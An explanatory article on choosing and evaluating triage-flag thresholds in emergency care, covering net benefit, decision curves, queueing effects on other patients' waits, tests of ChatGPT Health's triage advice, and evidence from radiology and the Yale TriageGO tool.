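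A hospital that knows the size of the error can recalibrate the model or move the threshold. If the predicted risks near the threshold are twice the true risks, a 10% threshold flags the same patients as a 5% threshold would with correct predictions. Recalibration is better if staff also see the percentage, since moving the threshold leaves a misleading number on the screen.

### Net benefit

Once the hospital has a cost ratio, it can check whether the flag does more good than harm overall. In 2006, the statisticians Vickers and Elkin proposed a measure called *net benefit*:

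net benefit = (true flags / *N*) − (false flags / *N*) × *t* / (1 − *t*)

*N* is the number of patients and *t* is the threshold. At a threshold of 5%, the weight *t*/(1 − *t*) is 1/19, so 19 false flags cancel out one true flag.

In the hypothetical department of 10,000 visits, the flag produced 160 true flags and 980 false ones. Counting each false flag as 1/19 of a true one, the false flags offset about 52 true flags, leaving a net of about 108. The flag is as useful as one that found 108 cases with no false flags. By the same calculation, flagging nobody scores zero, while flagging everybody finds all 200 cases but adds 9,800 false flags, for a score of 200 − 516, or −316.

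A *decision curve* shows the net benefit of using the model, flagging everybody and flagging nobody at each threshold. It is useful when people disagree about how bad a miss is compared with a false flag. With its hits and false flags held fixed, the department's flag beats flagging nobody if a miss is more than about 6 times as bad as a false flag, and beats flagging everybody unless a miss is more than about 220 times as bad. A doctor who considers a miss 10 times as bad and one who considers it 100 times as bad would choose different thresholds, but both should prefer this flag to flagging everybody or nobody.

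Net benefit also reflects calibration errors that barely change summary scores. In the earlier example, the model gave 500 patients a 3% risk when their true risk was 12%. This error lowered the flag's net benefit from about 96 to about 59 per 10,000 but hardly changed the Brier score.

The figure of 108 net true flags overstates the flag's benefit, because it includes patients whom the nurse would have sent through quickly anyway. Under the earlier assumptions about the nurses' accuracy and the model's errors, the flag would add only about 22 true flags and about 676 false ones among patients whom nurses leave at level 3 or below. If 19 false flags offset one true flag, the net benefit is 22.4 − 35.6, or about −13 true flags, so flagging these patients would do slightly more harm than good.

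This happens because patients whom a nurse has already judged less urgent have a lower real risk than the same data would suggest across the whole department, so the model's 5% is too high for them. The flag would still be worth having if missing a dissection is more than 30 times as harmful as an unnecessary urgent evaluation, which may well be right. But a hospital should calculate net benefit for the patients whose care the flag could change.

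### A decision curve from two Korean hospitals

Cha, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Vital Signs*, studied the records of 10,792 such patients, all adults whom nurses at two Korean hospitals had placed in the two least urgent levels of the national five-level scale. Staff later moved 941 (8.7%) to a more urgent level. The researchers trained a model to predict these changes from 43 items available at triage, including pain score, time since symptoms began and heart rate, and tested it on 2,165 patients held back from training. Its AUC was only 0.72, which is unsurprising because the nurses had already placed the patients who looked ill in more urgent levels.

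The paper gives sensitivity and the share of patients flagged at three thresholds. The net benefits below follow from those figures.

| Threshold | Implied cost ratio | Flagged, per 1,000 | Later upgrades caught, of 87 per 1,000 | Net benefit of the model, per 1,000 | Net benefit of flagging everyone, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 32 to 1 | 855 | 82 | 58 | 59 |
| 5% | 19 to 1 | 533 | 69 | 45 | 39 |
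| 10% | 9 to 1 | 254 | 50 | 27 | −14 |

Net benefit should be compared along a row. Down a column, 3% would look like the best threshold only because false flags count for less there.

At a 5% threshold, the model's advantage over flagging everyone is about 6 net true flags per 1,000 patients, equivalent to avoiding roughly 107 unnecessary reviews without missing anyone extra. The advantage is much larger at 10%, but there is none at 3%. Cha and colleagues report that the model beats flagging everyone from 3% to 20%, but their figures show it slightly behind at 3%, by less than one patient per 1,000, which could easily be chance. A department willing to accept 32 unnecessary reviews for each true flag, the ratio a 3% threshold implies, might as well have a nurse look again at every low-urgency patient.

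The model is well calibrated in the risk ranges relevant to these thresholds. Among patients with a predicted risk of 3% to 5%, about 4% later moved up, and among those with a predicted risk of 5% to 10%, about 7% did.

The choice of 5% as the main threshold is less convincing. The researchers chose it "on clinical grounds" and did not state how many unnecessary reviews would be as bad as one missed upgrade. A 5% threshold implies 19. That ratio may be too low for a torn aorta, but it seems high for a patient who should have been in level 3, the middle of the scale. Level 3 accounted for 94% of the upgrades, and only one of the 941 patients moved to level 1. An upgrade also reflects a clinician's later opinion, and some patients may have worsened after a correct first assessment.

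### Stated costs, targets, caps and defaults

A hospital can choose a threshold by stating how many times worse it is to miss a case than to assess a patient early unnecessarily. This ratio stays valid when the hospital replaces the model, provided the new one is calibrated, and anyone can challenge it because it is stated openly. Staff who have never had to give such a number may find it difficult, so it helps to ask how many patients they would assess early unnecessarily to find one case early. Answers will vary, but a range may be enough. Ratios from 10 to 30 correspond to thresholds from 9.1% to 3.2%, and a decision curve shows whether the flag is worthwhile throughout that range.

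Many clinicians would find it more natural to set a sensitivity target, such as catching 95% of cases. Such a target is easy to explain, and the hospital can check afterwards whether the flag met it, but it doesn't limit the number of unnecessary flags. In the Korean test data, lowering the threshold from 5% to 3% raised sensitivity from 79% to 94%. It caught 28 more patients and added 669 unnecessary flags, or about 24 for each extra patient. A weaker model would produce even more unnecessary flags at the same target. The target is also harder to check for a rare condition, because a hospital with 20 past cases can't tell a sensitivity of 95% from one of 85% with any confidence.

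A cap on flags is based on how many flagged patients staff can see early. If 50 patients arrive during a shift, the hypothetical department's model flags about six. If the doctors can see only three of those patients early, the hospital could raise the threshold until past data give an average of three flags per shift. The cap makes it realistic for doctors to see flagged patients early, and it still works if the model doubles or halves every risk estimate, because the order of the patients stays the same.

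But a cap does not depend on how ill the patients are. If the software enforces it strictly within each shift, a patient with a 12% risk may get no flag because three others arrived first, while on a quiet night a patient with a 2% risk gets one. Some variation is defensible, since an unnecessary flag does more harm when the department is full, but too much repeats the old habit of choosing triage levels to fit the free beds. A cap is more useful for checking whether there are enough staff. If the Korean hospitals could review only a quarter of their low-urgency patients, they would need a threshold of about 10% and would miss 43% of later upgrades. Managers who think a miss is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary review would then need more staff, because changing the threshold would not solve the problem.

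The vendor's default threshold is attractive to a small hospital that has too few cases to test alternatives. The published sensitivity and specificity were also measured at that threshold, so a hospital that changes it gives up some of the evidence. However, the vendor chose it for other patients, and perhaps by a rule with no clinical meaning. One common rule picks the threshold that maximises sensitivity plus specificity. For a calibrated model, that threshold equals the frequency of the condition. Using it amounts to counting a missed case as 49 times as harmful as an unnecessary flag where 2% of patients have the condition, but only 9 times as harmful where 10% do, even though a missed case doesn't become less harmful when the condition is more common.

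No single ratio is correct for every setting, as Yamin, Kelly and colleagues argue in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026). A crowded city department and a remote clinic may reasonably prefer different ratios, and so may a patient and a payer. The hospital's senior emergency doctors and nurses should therefore choose the ratio, with patients' representatives involved because misses harm patients. Analysts can then convert the ratio into a threshold and report the sensitivity and workload it would produce. The vendor should explain how it chose its default, but it is badly placed to weigh the extra work against the harm because it bears neither.

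### ChatGPT Health and 64 emergencies

A language model that advises people on whether to go to hospital also has a threshold, even if nobody set it. A dispute about ChatGPT Health, a consumer service for health questions, shows how hard it is for outsiders to identify this threshold. OpenAI announced the service on January 7, 2026, in *Introducing ChatGPT Health*, and a research team began testing it two days later.

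Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, wrote 30 clinical scenarios and presented each with and without objective data such as vital signs and laboratory results. This gave 60 vignettes. They varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether the message contained a remark that might bias the answer, such as someone playing down the symptoms. With 16 versions of each vignette, there were 960 responses. Each prompt told the service to use only the information given and to choose one of four answers, even if it would normally ask a question first. Doctors had agreed on the correct answers, allowing two adjacent answers in half of the vignettes. Results for the vignettes with a single correct answer were:

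| Correct advice | Responses | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35% | – | 65% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 77% | 1% | 22% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48% | 52% | – |

The service recognised only 48% of the emergencies, the figure that drew most attention. That percentage comes from 64 responses to just two scenarios. One was an asthma attack that had only partly eased after four uses of an inhaler, which the service under-triaged in 28 of 32 responses. The other was diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood, which it under-triaged in 5 of 32. In a supplementary test using textbook cases of stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and aortic dissection, it sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 responses.

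The service often seemed to identify the danger without recommending urgent evaluation. In one asthma response, it identified early signs of respiratory failure but still advised waiting, according to *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), a press release from Mount Sinai, the researchers' institution. One would expect this from a reasonable risk estimate combined with too high a threshold.

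### Telling a language model the cost ratio

Yamin and colleagues tested this explanation on the same vignettes. They left out the 384 responses for which doctors had accepted either the emergency department or a visit within 24–48 hours, leaving 576 vignette variants, of which 64 were emergencies. They could not test ChatGPT Health because the version in the original study was no longer available, so they used GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind it, and five others from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They ran each model at three levels of reasoning.

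The researchers asked a model in one query for the probability that the patient needed emergency care, and in a separate query for a yes-or-no decision on emergency care. Comparing the answers across many cases shows the probability at which the model switches from no to yes, and the formula converts that probability into a cost ratio. The researchers then repeated the decision query with a cost ratio stated in the prompt. For a ratio of 10 to 1, for example, they gave a missed emergency a cost of 10 and an unnecessary visit a cost of 1, and asked for the decision with the lower expected cost.

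The four models in the main comparison ranked the cases very well, with AUCs of 0.95 to 0.99. ChatGPT Health had caught 48% of emergencies while sending about 10% of the other cases to hospital. Without any stated ratio, the other models caught 94% to 100% of emergencies and sent 12% to 28% of the other cases to hospital. When GPT-5-mini was given a ratio of 5 or 10 to 1, the share of emergencies it sent to hospital rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in unnecessary referrals. On a wider set of 1,248 variants, which counted the doubtful cases as emergencies, the share rose by about 30%, with slightly more unnecessary referrals.

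Models differed in how well they followed a stated ratio. GPT and DeepSeek models with reasoning on followed it closely over most of the range from 1:100 to 100:1. GPT-5-mini with minimal reasoning and the DeepSeek models without reasoning hardly responded to it. The Claude models adjusted in the right direction but not far enough, especially at the extremes. A hospital using a language model would therefore have to measure how the model behaves when given the ratio.

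Yamin and colleagues conclude that much of the reported under-triage came from an unstated preference against sending people to hospital, but their evidence supports a weaker claim. Lowering a threshold catches more emergencies by referring more people, so it should also produce more unnecessary referrals. GPT-5-mini caught many more emergencies without an increase in unnecessary referrals, so something besides the threshold must have improved. The researchers acknowledge part of this problem. They note that at ChatGPT Health's rate of unnecessary referrals, GPT-5-mini's probabilities should have allowed it to catch more emergencies than ChatGPT Health did, and they suggest that ChatGPT Health did not apply one consistent cost ratio.

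The results for mild cases also count against the idea that ChatGPT Health was trying to spare hospitals and doctors, because it gave overly urgent advice in 65% of the cases that could stay at home. It was too cautious with mild illness and not cautious enough with emergencies, as if drawn towards the middle of the scale. One peer reviewer of *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* thought that this pattern probably reflected the distribution of the model's training data. The reanalysis hides half of the pattern because it reduces four answers to "emergency department or not". The models' own defaults also fit poorly with the idea of sparing hospitals and doctors. Judged against their own probabilities, the models all weighted missed emergencies more heavily than unnecessary referrals, though by very different amounts.

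The high AUCs also come from a narrow test. The 576 variants are 16 versions each of 36 synthetic vignettes, and only four of the 36 are emergencies. A model can get a high AUC by ranking two conditions above a few dozen milder complaints, which is much easier than finding one aortic dissection among several hundred patients with back pain.

### A disputed label and the form of the answer

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, challenged the headline figure more directly. They ran the original 60 vignettes, without the 16 variations, through six newer models. They changed the wording of the message, the form of the answer or both. The rates of under-triage for the four emergency vignettes were:

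| | Model must pick a letter | Model answers in prose |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 17% | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might write it | 21% | 50% |

The clinical facts were the same throughout. Two language models converted the prose answers into letters, and every answer they scored as too low was labeled as advice to see a doctor within 24–48 hours. Many of these answers were more urgent than that. For ketoacidosis without laboratory results, the typical advice was to check glucose and ketones at once, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them.

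In Pauker and Kassirer's terms, this advice falls between the two thresholds, where the right step is a test. A four-letter scale has no option for it. Across all 60 vignettes, 60% of the prose answers made the next step depend on something the patient still had to find out. The effect can't be attributed to scoring alone, though, because the researchers collected separate responses for each format and the models may have given different advice. The researchers also did not test ChatGPT Health.

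Their doubts about the asthma case matter more for the 48%. The doctor who checked the answers disagreed that a patient who could still speak in full sentences after four inhaler doses needed to go to an emergency department immediately. The original researchers based their label on asthma guidelines and pointed to laboratory values suggesting impending respiratory failure. Without the asthma case, the under-triage rate falls from 33 of 64 to 5 of 32, or 16%. A cost ratio can't settle this disagreement, because the disagreement is about which patients count as missed cases.

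The service has changed since the test. In June 2026, OpenAI announced in *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* that a newer model, GPT-5.5 Instant, was better at recognising when someone may need urgent care. The company began offering its health features to US users in July (*Launching Health in ChatGPT*, 2026). According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI highlights ChatGPT health improvements*, the evidence includes higher combined scores on health evaluations that cover accuracy, communication and when to send people for care. A combined score can't show how many emergencies the new model misses or how many people it sends to hospital unnecessarily.

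### Fitting a threshold to local cases

Yamin and colleagues found that most of their models were poorly calibrated even though they ranked patients well, so using the formula's threshold directly would have produced the wrong cost ratio. They propose fitting the threshold to cases that local clinicians have reviewed. For each possible threshold, the software multiplies the number of missed cases by the cost ratio and adds the number of unnecessary flags. It then keeps the threshold with the lowest total. If a model estimates every risk at twice its true value, the fitted threshold will be about twice the formula's, and the flag will still go to the right patients.

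This works for any predictive model, but it offsets calibration errors only while they stay the same. It also can't fix a poor ranking, as with the group whose predicted risk is 3% and true risk is 12%. Yamin and colleagues chose and assessed their thresholds on the same vignettes, which makes the results look better than they would on new patients.

The reviewed cases must also resemble the hospital's own arrivals. Emergencies made up 11% of the main vignette set, so a threshold fitted to that set would probably be too low for a department where only 2% of patients have the condition. A larger share of the patients just above the threshold would be flagged unnecessarily. A silent trial, which runs the model on live patients without showing staff the results, can supply a realistic mix. But 1,000 consecutive visits at 2% would include only about 20 patients with the condition. If one missed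 case counts as much as 19 unnecessary flags, one unusual patient could shift the fitted threshold considerably.

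## What a flag does to other patients' waits

A flag doesn't add a doctor, so if the doctors are already busy, the time that flagged patients save is added to other patients' waits. This delay is part of the harm from an unnecessary flag, and queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives a rough estimate of its size.

### One doctor, five patients an hour

Suppose one doctor sees all the patients in a queue, finishing with each before starting on the next. Patients arrive at random, five an hour on average. Assessments average 10 minutes and follow an exponential distribution, in which most are short and a few are very long.

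This doctor could see six patients an hour, which is more than arrive on average. Patients seen in order of arrival still wait 50 minutes on average, because they tend to arrive in clusters and the doctor can't use quiet periods to see patients who haven't arrived yet.

Now the hospital introduces a flag, and flagged patients go ahead of all unflagged patients. Let *r* be the share of the doctor's working time that flagged patients take up. If the software flags 10% of patients, one flagged patient arrives every two hours and takes 10 minutes to treat, so *r* is 1/12.

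A flagged patient waits an average of 8.3 minutes for the doctor to finish with any current patient. The doctor is busy five-sixths of the time, and because assessment lengths are exponentially distributed, the time left in an assessment averages 10 minutes however long it has already lasted. Including the wait for other flagged patients ahead, the average is 8.3/(1 − *r*) minutes.

When an unflagged patient arrives, the doctor has an average of 50 minutes of work waiting, regardless of the order in which the doctor sees patients. Flagged patients who arrive during the unflagged patient's wait go ahead, which raises the average wait to 50/(1 − *r*) minutes.

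| Share of patients flagged | Average wait, flagged | Average wait, not flagged | Average wait, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50 min | 50 min |
| 10% | 9.1 min | 54.5 min | 50 min |
| 40% | 12.5 min | 75 min | 50 min |
| Everyone | 50 min | – | 50 min |

When 10% of patients are flagged, each flagged patient waits 41 minutes less, and for every flagged patient, nine others each wait 4.5 minutes longer. This is worthwhile if the flagged patient is seriously ill. When 40% are flagged, each unflagged patient waits 25 minutes longer, and flagged patients save less time than at 10% because they queue behind one another.

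### The conservation law and its conditions

The fixed average in the last column follows from a general result, which Kleinrock (1965), in *A conservation law for a wide class of queueing disciplines*, proved for random arrivals. Take each group's arrival rate times its average assessment length, ρ, and multiply by its average wait, *W*. The sum over all groups is the same whatever order the doctor follows:

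Σ ρₚ*W*ₚ = constant

With 10% of patients flagged, the weighted sum of the waits is (1/12 × 9.1) + (9/12 × 54.5), or about 41.7, the same as 5/6 × 50 for a single queue.

Lui notes in *Computer System Performance Evaluation* that the law holds only if reordering neither creates nor removes work, but a flag may well create some. The radiologist Curtis Langlotz told Imaging Technology News in *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that software that flags scans can slow radiology down, because someone has to work out which detections are false.

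In a busy queue, even a little extra work can make waits much longer. If each flag in the example adds 5 minutes to the assessment and the software flags 10% of patients, unflagged patients wait 86 minutes instead of 54.5. The doctor had only 10 spare minutes in each hour, and the extra checking takes a quarter of them.

The law also weights each patient's wait by how long they take to assess, so the plain average stays at 50 minutes only because flagged and unflagged patients take equally long. Virtamo, in *Queueing Theory / Priority queues*, gives the example of a copying machine, where people usually let someone with a single page go first, which lowers the average wait. A flag may raise it, since very ill patients tend to need more of a doctor's time. Suppose the flagged 10% take 20 minutes each and the others 8.9, which keeps the doctor as busy as before. Without a flag, patients wait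 55.6 minutes on average. With it, flagged patients wait 11 minutes and the others 67, so the overall average rises to 61.

### The sick patient without a flag

The patients who wait longer include those with the dangerous condition whom the model misses. In the hypothetical department of 10,000 visits, the software flags 11.4% of patients and catches 160 of the 200 who have the condition. If they all went through the one-doctor queue, the 160 would wait about 9 minutes and the 40 missed patients about 55. Without the model, all 200 would wait about 50 minutes, so flagging would shorten the wait by about 41 minutes for each patient caught and lengthen it by about 5 for each patient missed.

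A single average hides this. Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2024), in *Applying queueing theory to evaluate wait-time-savings of triage algorithms*, scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), calculate the average wait of patients with the condition as

(sensitivity × flagged wait) + ((1 − sensitivity) × unflagged wait)

In this department, the flag cuts the average wait for urgent patients from 50 minutes to 18. None of them waits about 18 minutes, though, because those the flag catches wait much less and those it misses wait much more.

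A five-minute delay will rarely decide whether a patient survives, but the delay grows quickly with the number of flags. Cha and colleagues' data on low-urgency patients at two Korean hospitals give realistic combinations of flags and misses at three thresholds. Those combinations would produce the waits below in the one-doctor queue. The "sick" patients are those whom staff later moved to a more urgent level.

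| Threshold | Patients flagged | Sick patients missed | Wait if flagged | Wait if missed | Average wait, all sick patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 43% | 11 min | 63 min | 33 min |
| 5% | 53% | 21% | 15 min | 90 min | 31 min |
| 3% | 86% | 6% | 29 min | 174 min | 37 min |

Sick patients do worse overall when the threshold is lowered from 5% to 3%. Far fewer of them go unflagged, but each unflagged sick patient waits nearly three hours. Flagged sick patients also wait longer than at 5%, because almost everyone else is flagged too.

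The waiting times in minutes depend on the assumption of a single busy doctor, and in practice a nurse would probably recheck someone who had been waiting for three hours. Still, the pattern shows a problem with the usual way of choosing a threshold, which is to use a cost ratio that treats the harm of a missed case as fixed. In a full department, that harm increases with every flag the software raises for another patient.

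### Suspicious scans on a radiologist's list

Most of the evidence on reordering comes from radiology, where computers record when a scan was ready and when a radiologist reported it. Radiologists work through a list of scans, and *computer-aided triage and notification* software moves suspicious scans up the list or sends an alert. Each product usually looks for one condition, such as a brain haemorrhage, a blocked brain artery (large vessel occlusion) or a lung clot (pulmonary embolism). Yap (2026) reports in *With AI tool, SGH detects brain bleeding from CT scans* that Singapore General Hospital now uses one such tool, iScreen, to check scans for brain bleeding within minutes.

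How much time this saves depends mostly on how long the list is. Thompson and colleagues modelled one radiologist who spends 10 minutes on each scan and uses software with 95% sensitivity and 89% specificity, the averages for 82 FDA-cleared products. One scan in ten showed the disease. When the radiologist was busy 80% of the time, the software saved patients with the disease about 36 minutes on average. (Thompson and colleagues also mention a saving of about an hour at this workload, but that can't be right for this radiologist, because the average wait without software is only 40 minutes.) In a quiet clinic, where the radiologist was busy 30% of the time, the software saved them about 2 minutes.

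These figures assume that the radiologist stops other work to read a flagged scan as soon as it arrives, so they are close to the most time the software could save. By the same calculation, a patient whose disease the software missed would wait about 49 minutes in the busy clinic, 9 minutes longer than without the software.

A flag can lengthen the wait for patients with other emergencies on the same list. In *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*, also from the FDA, Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) simulated a radiologist reading brain scans at 30 minutes each, first with software that flagged only blocked arteries. At the setting that saved patients with blockages the most time, patients with subdural bleeding (under the brain's outer lining) waited up to 15 minutes longer on average. As the software flagged more scans without a blockage,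 this delay grew to about 50 minutes.

The researchers then simulated software for both blocked arteries and subdural bleeding, and added patients with subarachnoid bleeding (around the brain itself), for which there was no software. The first two groups waited less. The subarachnoid patients waited about 20 minutes longer on average, according to the formulas above, on top of a normal wait of two hours. A few of them waited less because the software mistook their bleeding for subdural bleeding. The researchers had ranked subarachnoid bleeding as more urgent than subdural bleeding, so the software was moving less urgent patients ahead of more urgent ones only because there was software for their condition.

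Mastrianni and colleagues have not checked these delays against hospital records. Doing so would require knowing every condition on a radiologist's list and when each scan was opened. A hospital can still run the simulation with its own numbers. The software is free, and the FDA added it to its *Catalog of Regulatory Science Tools to Help Assess New Medical Devices* in May 2026.

### Time savings in real hospitals

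The best check of the queueing models comes from the University of Chicago. Thompson, Fergus and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time*, compared 623 scans showing lung clots from before the hospital installed triage software with 1,060 from afterwards. During working hours, the average time from scan to first report fell by 22 minutes, from 68.9 to 46.7 (95% confidence interval for the reduction, 6 to 39 minutes). On nights, weekends and holidays, it fell by only 3 minutes, which could easily be due to chance.

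A comparison of earlier and later years can also reflect other changes in a hospital, and the researchers had to discard nearly a third of the scans because the recorded times were impossible. But the contrast between busy and quiet hours is hard to explain without the queue. Their model, which used the hospital's own arrival and reading times, had predicted savings of about 30 minutes in busy hours and 2 minutes in quiet hours. It also predicted that adding a fourth radiologist during working hours would reduce the software's benefit to almost nothing, because there would be hardly any queue.

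Differences in queues may also explain why earlier studies disagree. Thompson and colleagues cite one that found a saving of 7 minutes for lung clots, which was not statistically significant, and another that found a significant saving of 12 minutes. A third study looked at incidental clots, which are found on scans done for other reasons. The median time to a report fell from 7,772 minutes, more than five days, to 148. Scans that nobody considers urgent can wait for days, so moving one to the top of the list saves far more time. But a further study of incidental clots found no significant change, so the length of the queue can't be the only factor.

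Results for brain haemorrhage are no more consistent. Researchers at the University of Alabama at Birmingham followed nearly 10,000 head scans in 2021 and found that triage software did not speed up reports. The average time for scans with bleeding rose, according to Radiology Business' *AI triage system fails to improve radiologist performance or turnaround times*. Moving those scans up the list should not slow them down, so the rise may be due to extra checking, though a busier period or chance could also explain it.

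A larger study at the University of Washington, covering more than 20,000 emergency visits, was more favourable. Yesil (2026) reports in *AI Head CT Triaging Cuts ER Delays* that the time to a report fell from 214 to 201 minutes. If that is an average over all head scans, reordering alone is unlikely to explain the drop, because it mainly moves waiting time from one patient to another. Yesil also emphasises that patients with a positive AI result reached a hospital bed in a median of 423.5 minutes, compared with 523 for those with a negative one. This is weak evidence for the software, since doctors would hurry to admit patients with a brain haemorrhage anyway. The software's sensitivity was 79.3%, so about one haemorrhage in five stayed in the ordinary queue.

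Radiologists can limit the harm from false flags by glancing at a flagged scan before deciding whether to read it next. In a study summarised by Aidoc, which sells triage software, radiologists could see key images from each flagged scan. Reports took 12.9 minutes on average for new haemorrhages, 16.2 for false flags and 15.7 for unflagged scans. Falsely flagged scans did not move ahead of unflagged ones, which suggests that the radiologists were using their own judgement. A flag could save at most a few minutes in that department.

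### When unflagged patients lose nothing

Flags can lengthen unflagged patients' waits, even though those patients keep their place relative to one another. In the one-doctor example with 40% flagged, an average of two and a half flagged patients arrive during an unflagged patient's wait and are seen first, taking 10 minutes each. In three situations, flags add little or nothing to unflagged patients' waits.

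Flags add little to other patients' waits when there are very few of them. In Chicago, lung clots appeared on only 0.3% of the scans on the radiologists' lists. Including false flags, the software moved up about one scan in 200, so it probably delayed the other patients by less than a minute each. A patient whose clot the software missed waited about as long as they would have without it. The delays grow as a hospital buys more products, each with its own small share of flags.

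Spare capacity has a similar effect. If only three patients an hour arrive in the one-doctor queue, patients wait an average of 10 minutes without a flag. With 10% flagged, the flagged patients wait 5.3 minutes and the others 10.5, so no one gains or loses much. The same department may be far busier by evening. At 5.5 patients an hour, the average wait without a flag is 110 minutes, and the flag adds 11 minutes for unflagged patients. A hospital that measures delays only over the whole day could miss this increase.

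The third is when a separate team sees the flagged patients. If a second doctor in the example saw only the flagged 10%, those patients would wait less than a minute and the others 30 minutes, both less than the 50 minutes they would wait with one doctor. But this improvement comes from adding a doctor, because if the two doctors shared the queue without a flag, everyone would wait about 2 minutes. And if the second doctor came from another part of the hospital, the patients there would wait instead.

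Stroke care comes closest to this arrangement, because many hospitals already have a team on call to remove clots from blocked brain arteries. Viz.ai's software sends an alert to clinicians' and radiologists' phones within moments of the scan, according to UTHealth Houston, so the team can start preparing before the scan reaches the top of anyone's list.

*Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* (Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial of these alerts at four Houston stroke centres. The trial used a *stepped-wedge* design, in which hospitals start using the software one after another in random order, so each has a period without it and a period with it. According to Diagnostic Imaging, 140 patients were treated before the software was introduced and 103 with it. The alerts brought clot removal forward by 11 minutes, according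 to AuntMinnie's *AI reduces treatment times in stroke patients*. Sheth (2023) reported in *Effect Of Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection On Endovascular Therapy Treatment Rate* that the alerts did not significantly change the share of patients with a blocked artery who had the procedure.

The 11-minute figure is better evidence than most of the radiology results because it comes from a randomised trial and measures time to treatment rather than time to a report. But the 243 patients all had a clot removed, so the figure doesn't show whether other patients waited longer while the stroke team responded to alerts. That would depend on how many alerts were false and what the team would otherwise have been doing.

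## Evidence that flags improve care

A flag helps a patient only if someone acts on it and the earlier treatment works better than later treatment would have. Most research on triage models measures only how accurately a model would have sorted past patients. Studies that compare a hospital before and after it introduced a flag measure care, but they can't separate the flag's effect from everything else that changed in the meantime. Comparing patients just above a threshold with patients just below it removes much of this confounding, and a randomised trial removes more. Studies using these two methods are rarer, and most have involved patients who had already been through triage.

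### Accuracy on past and new patients

*Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments* (Mohamed, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies of triage models, the largest covering 2.6 million visits. The AUCs ranged from 0.642, not far above guessing, to 0.991. All 14 studies used past records. Three reported calibration, and five tested the model on outside data. Only one showed a direct improvement in care, a reduction in missed ECGs.

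Tests on past records can also count a model's correct flag as a false positive. This happens when a nurse spots a sick patient early and prompt treatment prevents a collapse, because the record then shows that the patient never became critically ill.

Testing a model on new patients as they arrive is better, because the model can use only the data that exist at the time. Researchers at the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York did this in six emergency departments in September and October 2024, according to epocrates' *AI triage tool lightens clinical load with early admission predictions* (2025). Across 46,912 visits, the model predicted hospital admission with 85.4% accuracy, compared with 81.6% for the triage nurses. Its sensitivity was 70.8%, compared with 64.8% for the nurses. Combining the two predictions did not help. Because the study tested only the accuracy of the predictions, it can't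 show whether patients do better when staff act on them.

### The Yale triage tool

The fullest account of a triage flag in daily use is *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care* (Taylor, Chmura and colleagues, 2025), which covers three emergency departments in the Yale New Haven health system. Levin and colleagues later reused the data for their economic study. The departments used TriageGO, a tool from Johns Hopkins University. Hospitals in Maryland, Florida and Connecticut have used it, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Tool Developed to Assist with Triage in the Emergency Department*.

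TriageGO uses the patient's age, sex, means of arrival, vital signs, main complaint and current medical problems. Its model is a *random forest*, which averages the answers of many decision trees, each fitted to a different sample of past patients. Each department has its own version. The model estimates three probabilities:

- critical care, meaning death in hospital or admission to intensive care
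- emergency surgery, meaning an operation within 12 hours of the decision on where the patient goes next
- admission to hospital

If the predicted risk of critical care or emergency surgery reaches its threshold, the tool recommends level 1 or 2. For everyone else, the probability of admission guides the choice between levels 3, 4 and 5. The recommendation appears within seconds, with the reasons in plain language. The nurse then decides on the level.

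The tool therefore both flags patients for urgent evaluation and identifies those who can safely go to the area for minor problems. The study tested these two functions together.

The departments adopted the tool at different times between May 2021 and April 2023. The researchers compared the 180 days before adoption with the 180 days after it at each site. Levin and colleagues give the figures for levels 3 to 5, and subtraction gives the first row:

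| Level the nurse assigned | Before | After | Change in number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 22,769 (27.3%) | 22,721 (24.9%) | −48 |
| 3 | 40,701 (48.8%) | 36,223 (39.7%) | −4,478 |
| 4 or 5 | 19,934 (23.9%) | 32,300 (35.4%) | +12,366 |
| All visits | 83,404 | 91,244 | +7,840 |

The number of high-acuity patients hardly changed, but the share of low-acuity patients (level 4 or 5) rose by 48%.

Jikguard's *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025) reports that nurses using the tool identified a larger share of the patients who went on to die in hospital or enter intensive care. This is encouraging, because greater caution alone would have raised the share of patients assigned to level 1 or 2, and that share fell. Either the nurses were sorting patients better or the patients themselves had changed.

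The mix of patients probably changed somewhat. For a department that started in May 2021, the "before" period included the second winter of the pandemic, when many people with minor problems avoided hospitals. If all 7,840 extra visits were for mild problems, they would explain almost two-thirds of the rise in low-acuity assignments. They can't explain the rest, because the number of patients at level 3 fell by nearly 4,500, so nurses must have been assigning lower acuity to some patients they would previously have placed at level 3. The half-year periods also covered different seasons. A department that started in April or May had mostly winter before and mostly summer after.

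Median length of stay fell from 311 minutes to 292. After adjusting for other differences between the periods, the researchers attributed 15.6 minutes of the 19-minute reduction to the tool. Scott Levin, one of the tool's developers, told Johns Hopkins Medicine that finding more low-risk patients gets them onto faster pathways and out of the department sooner. If that mainly explains the shorter stays, the reduction is weak evidence for urgent-evaluation flags. High-acuity patients also reached critical care more than two hours sooner, according to Jikguard, which is more relevant. But the time to reach critical care also depends on whether intensive care has a free bed, and beds were scarcer during the pandemic.

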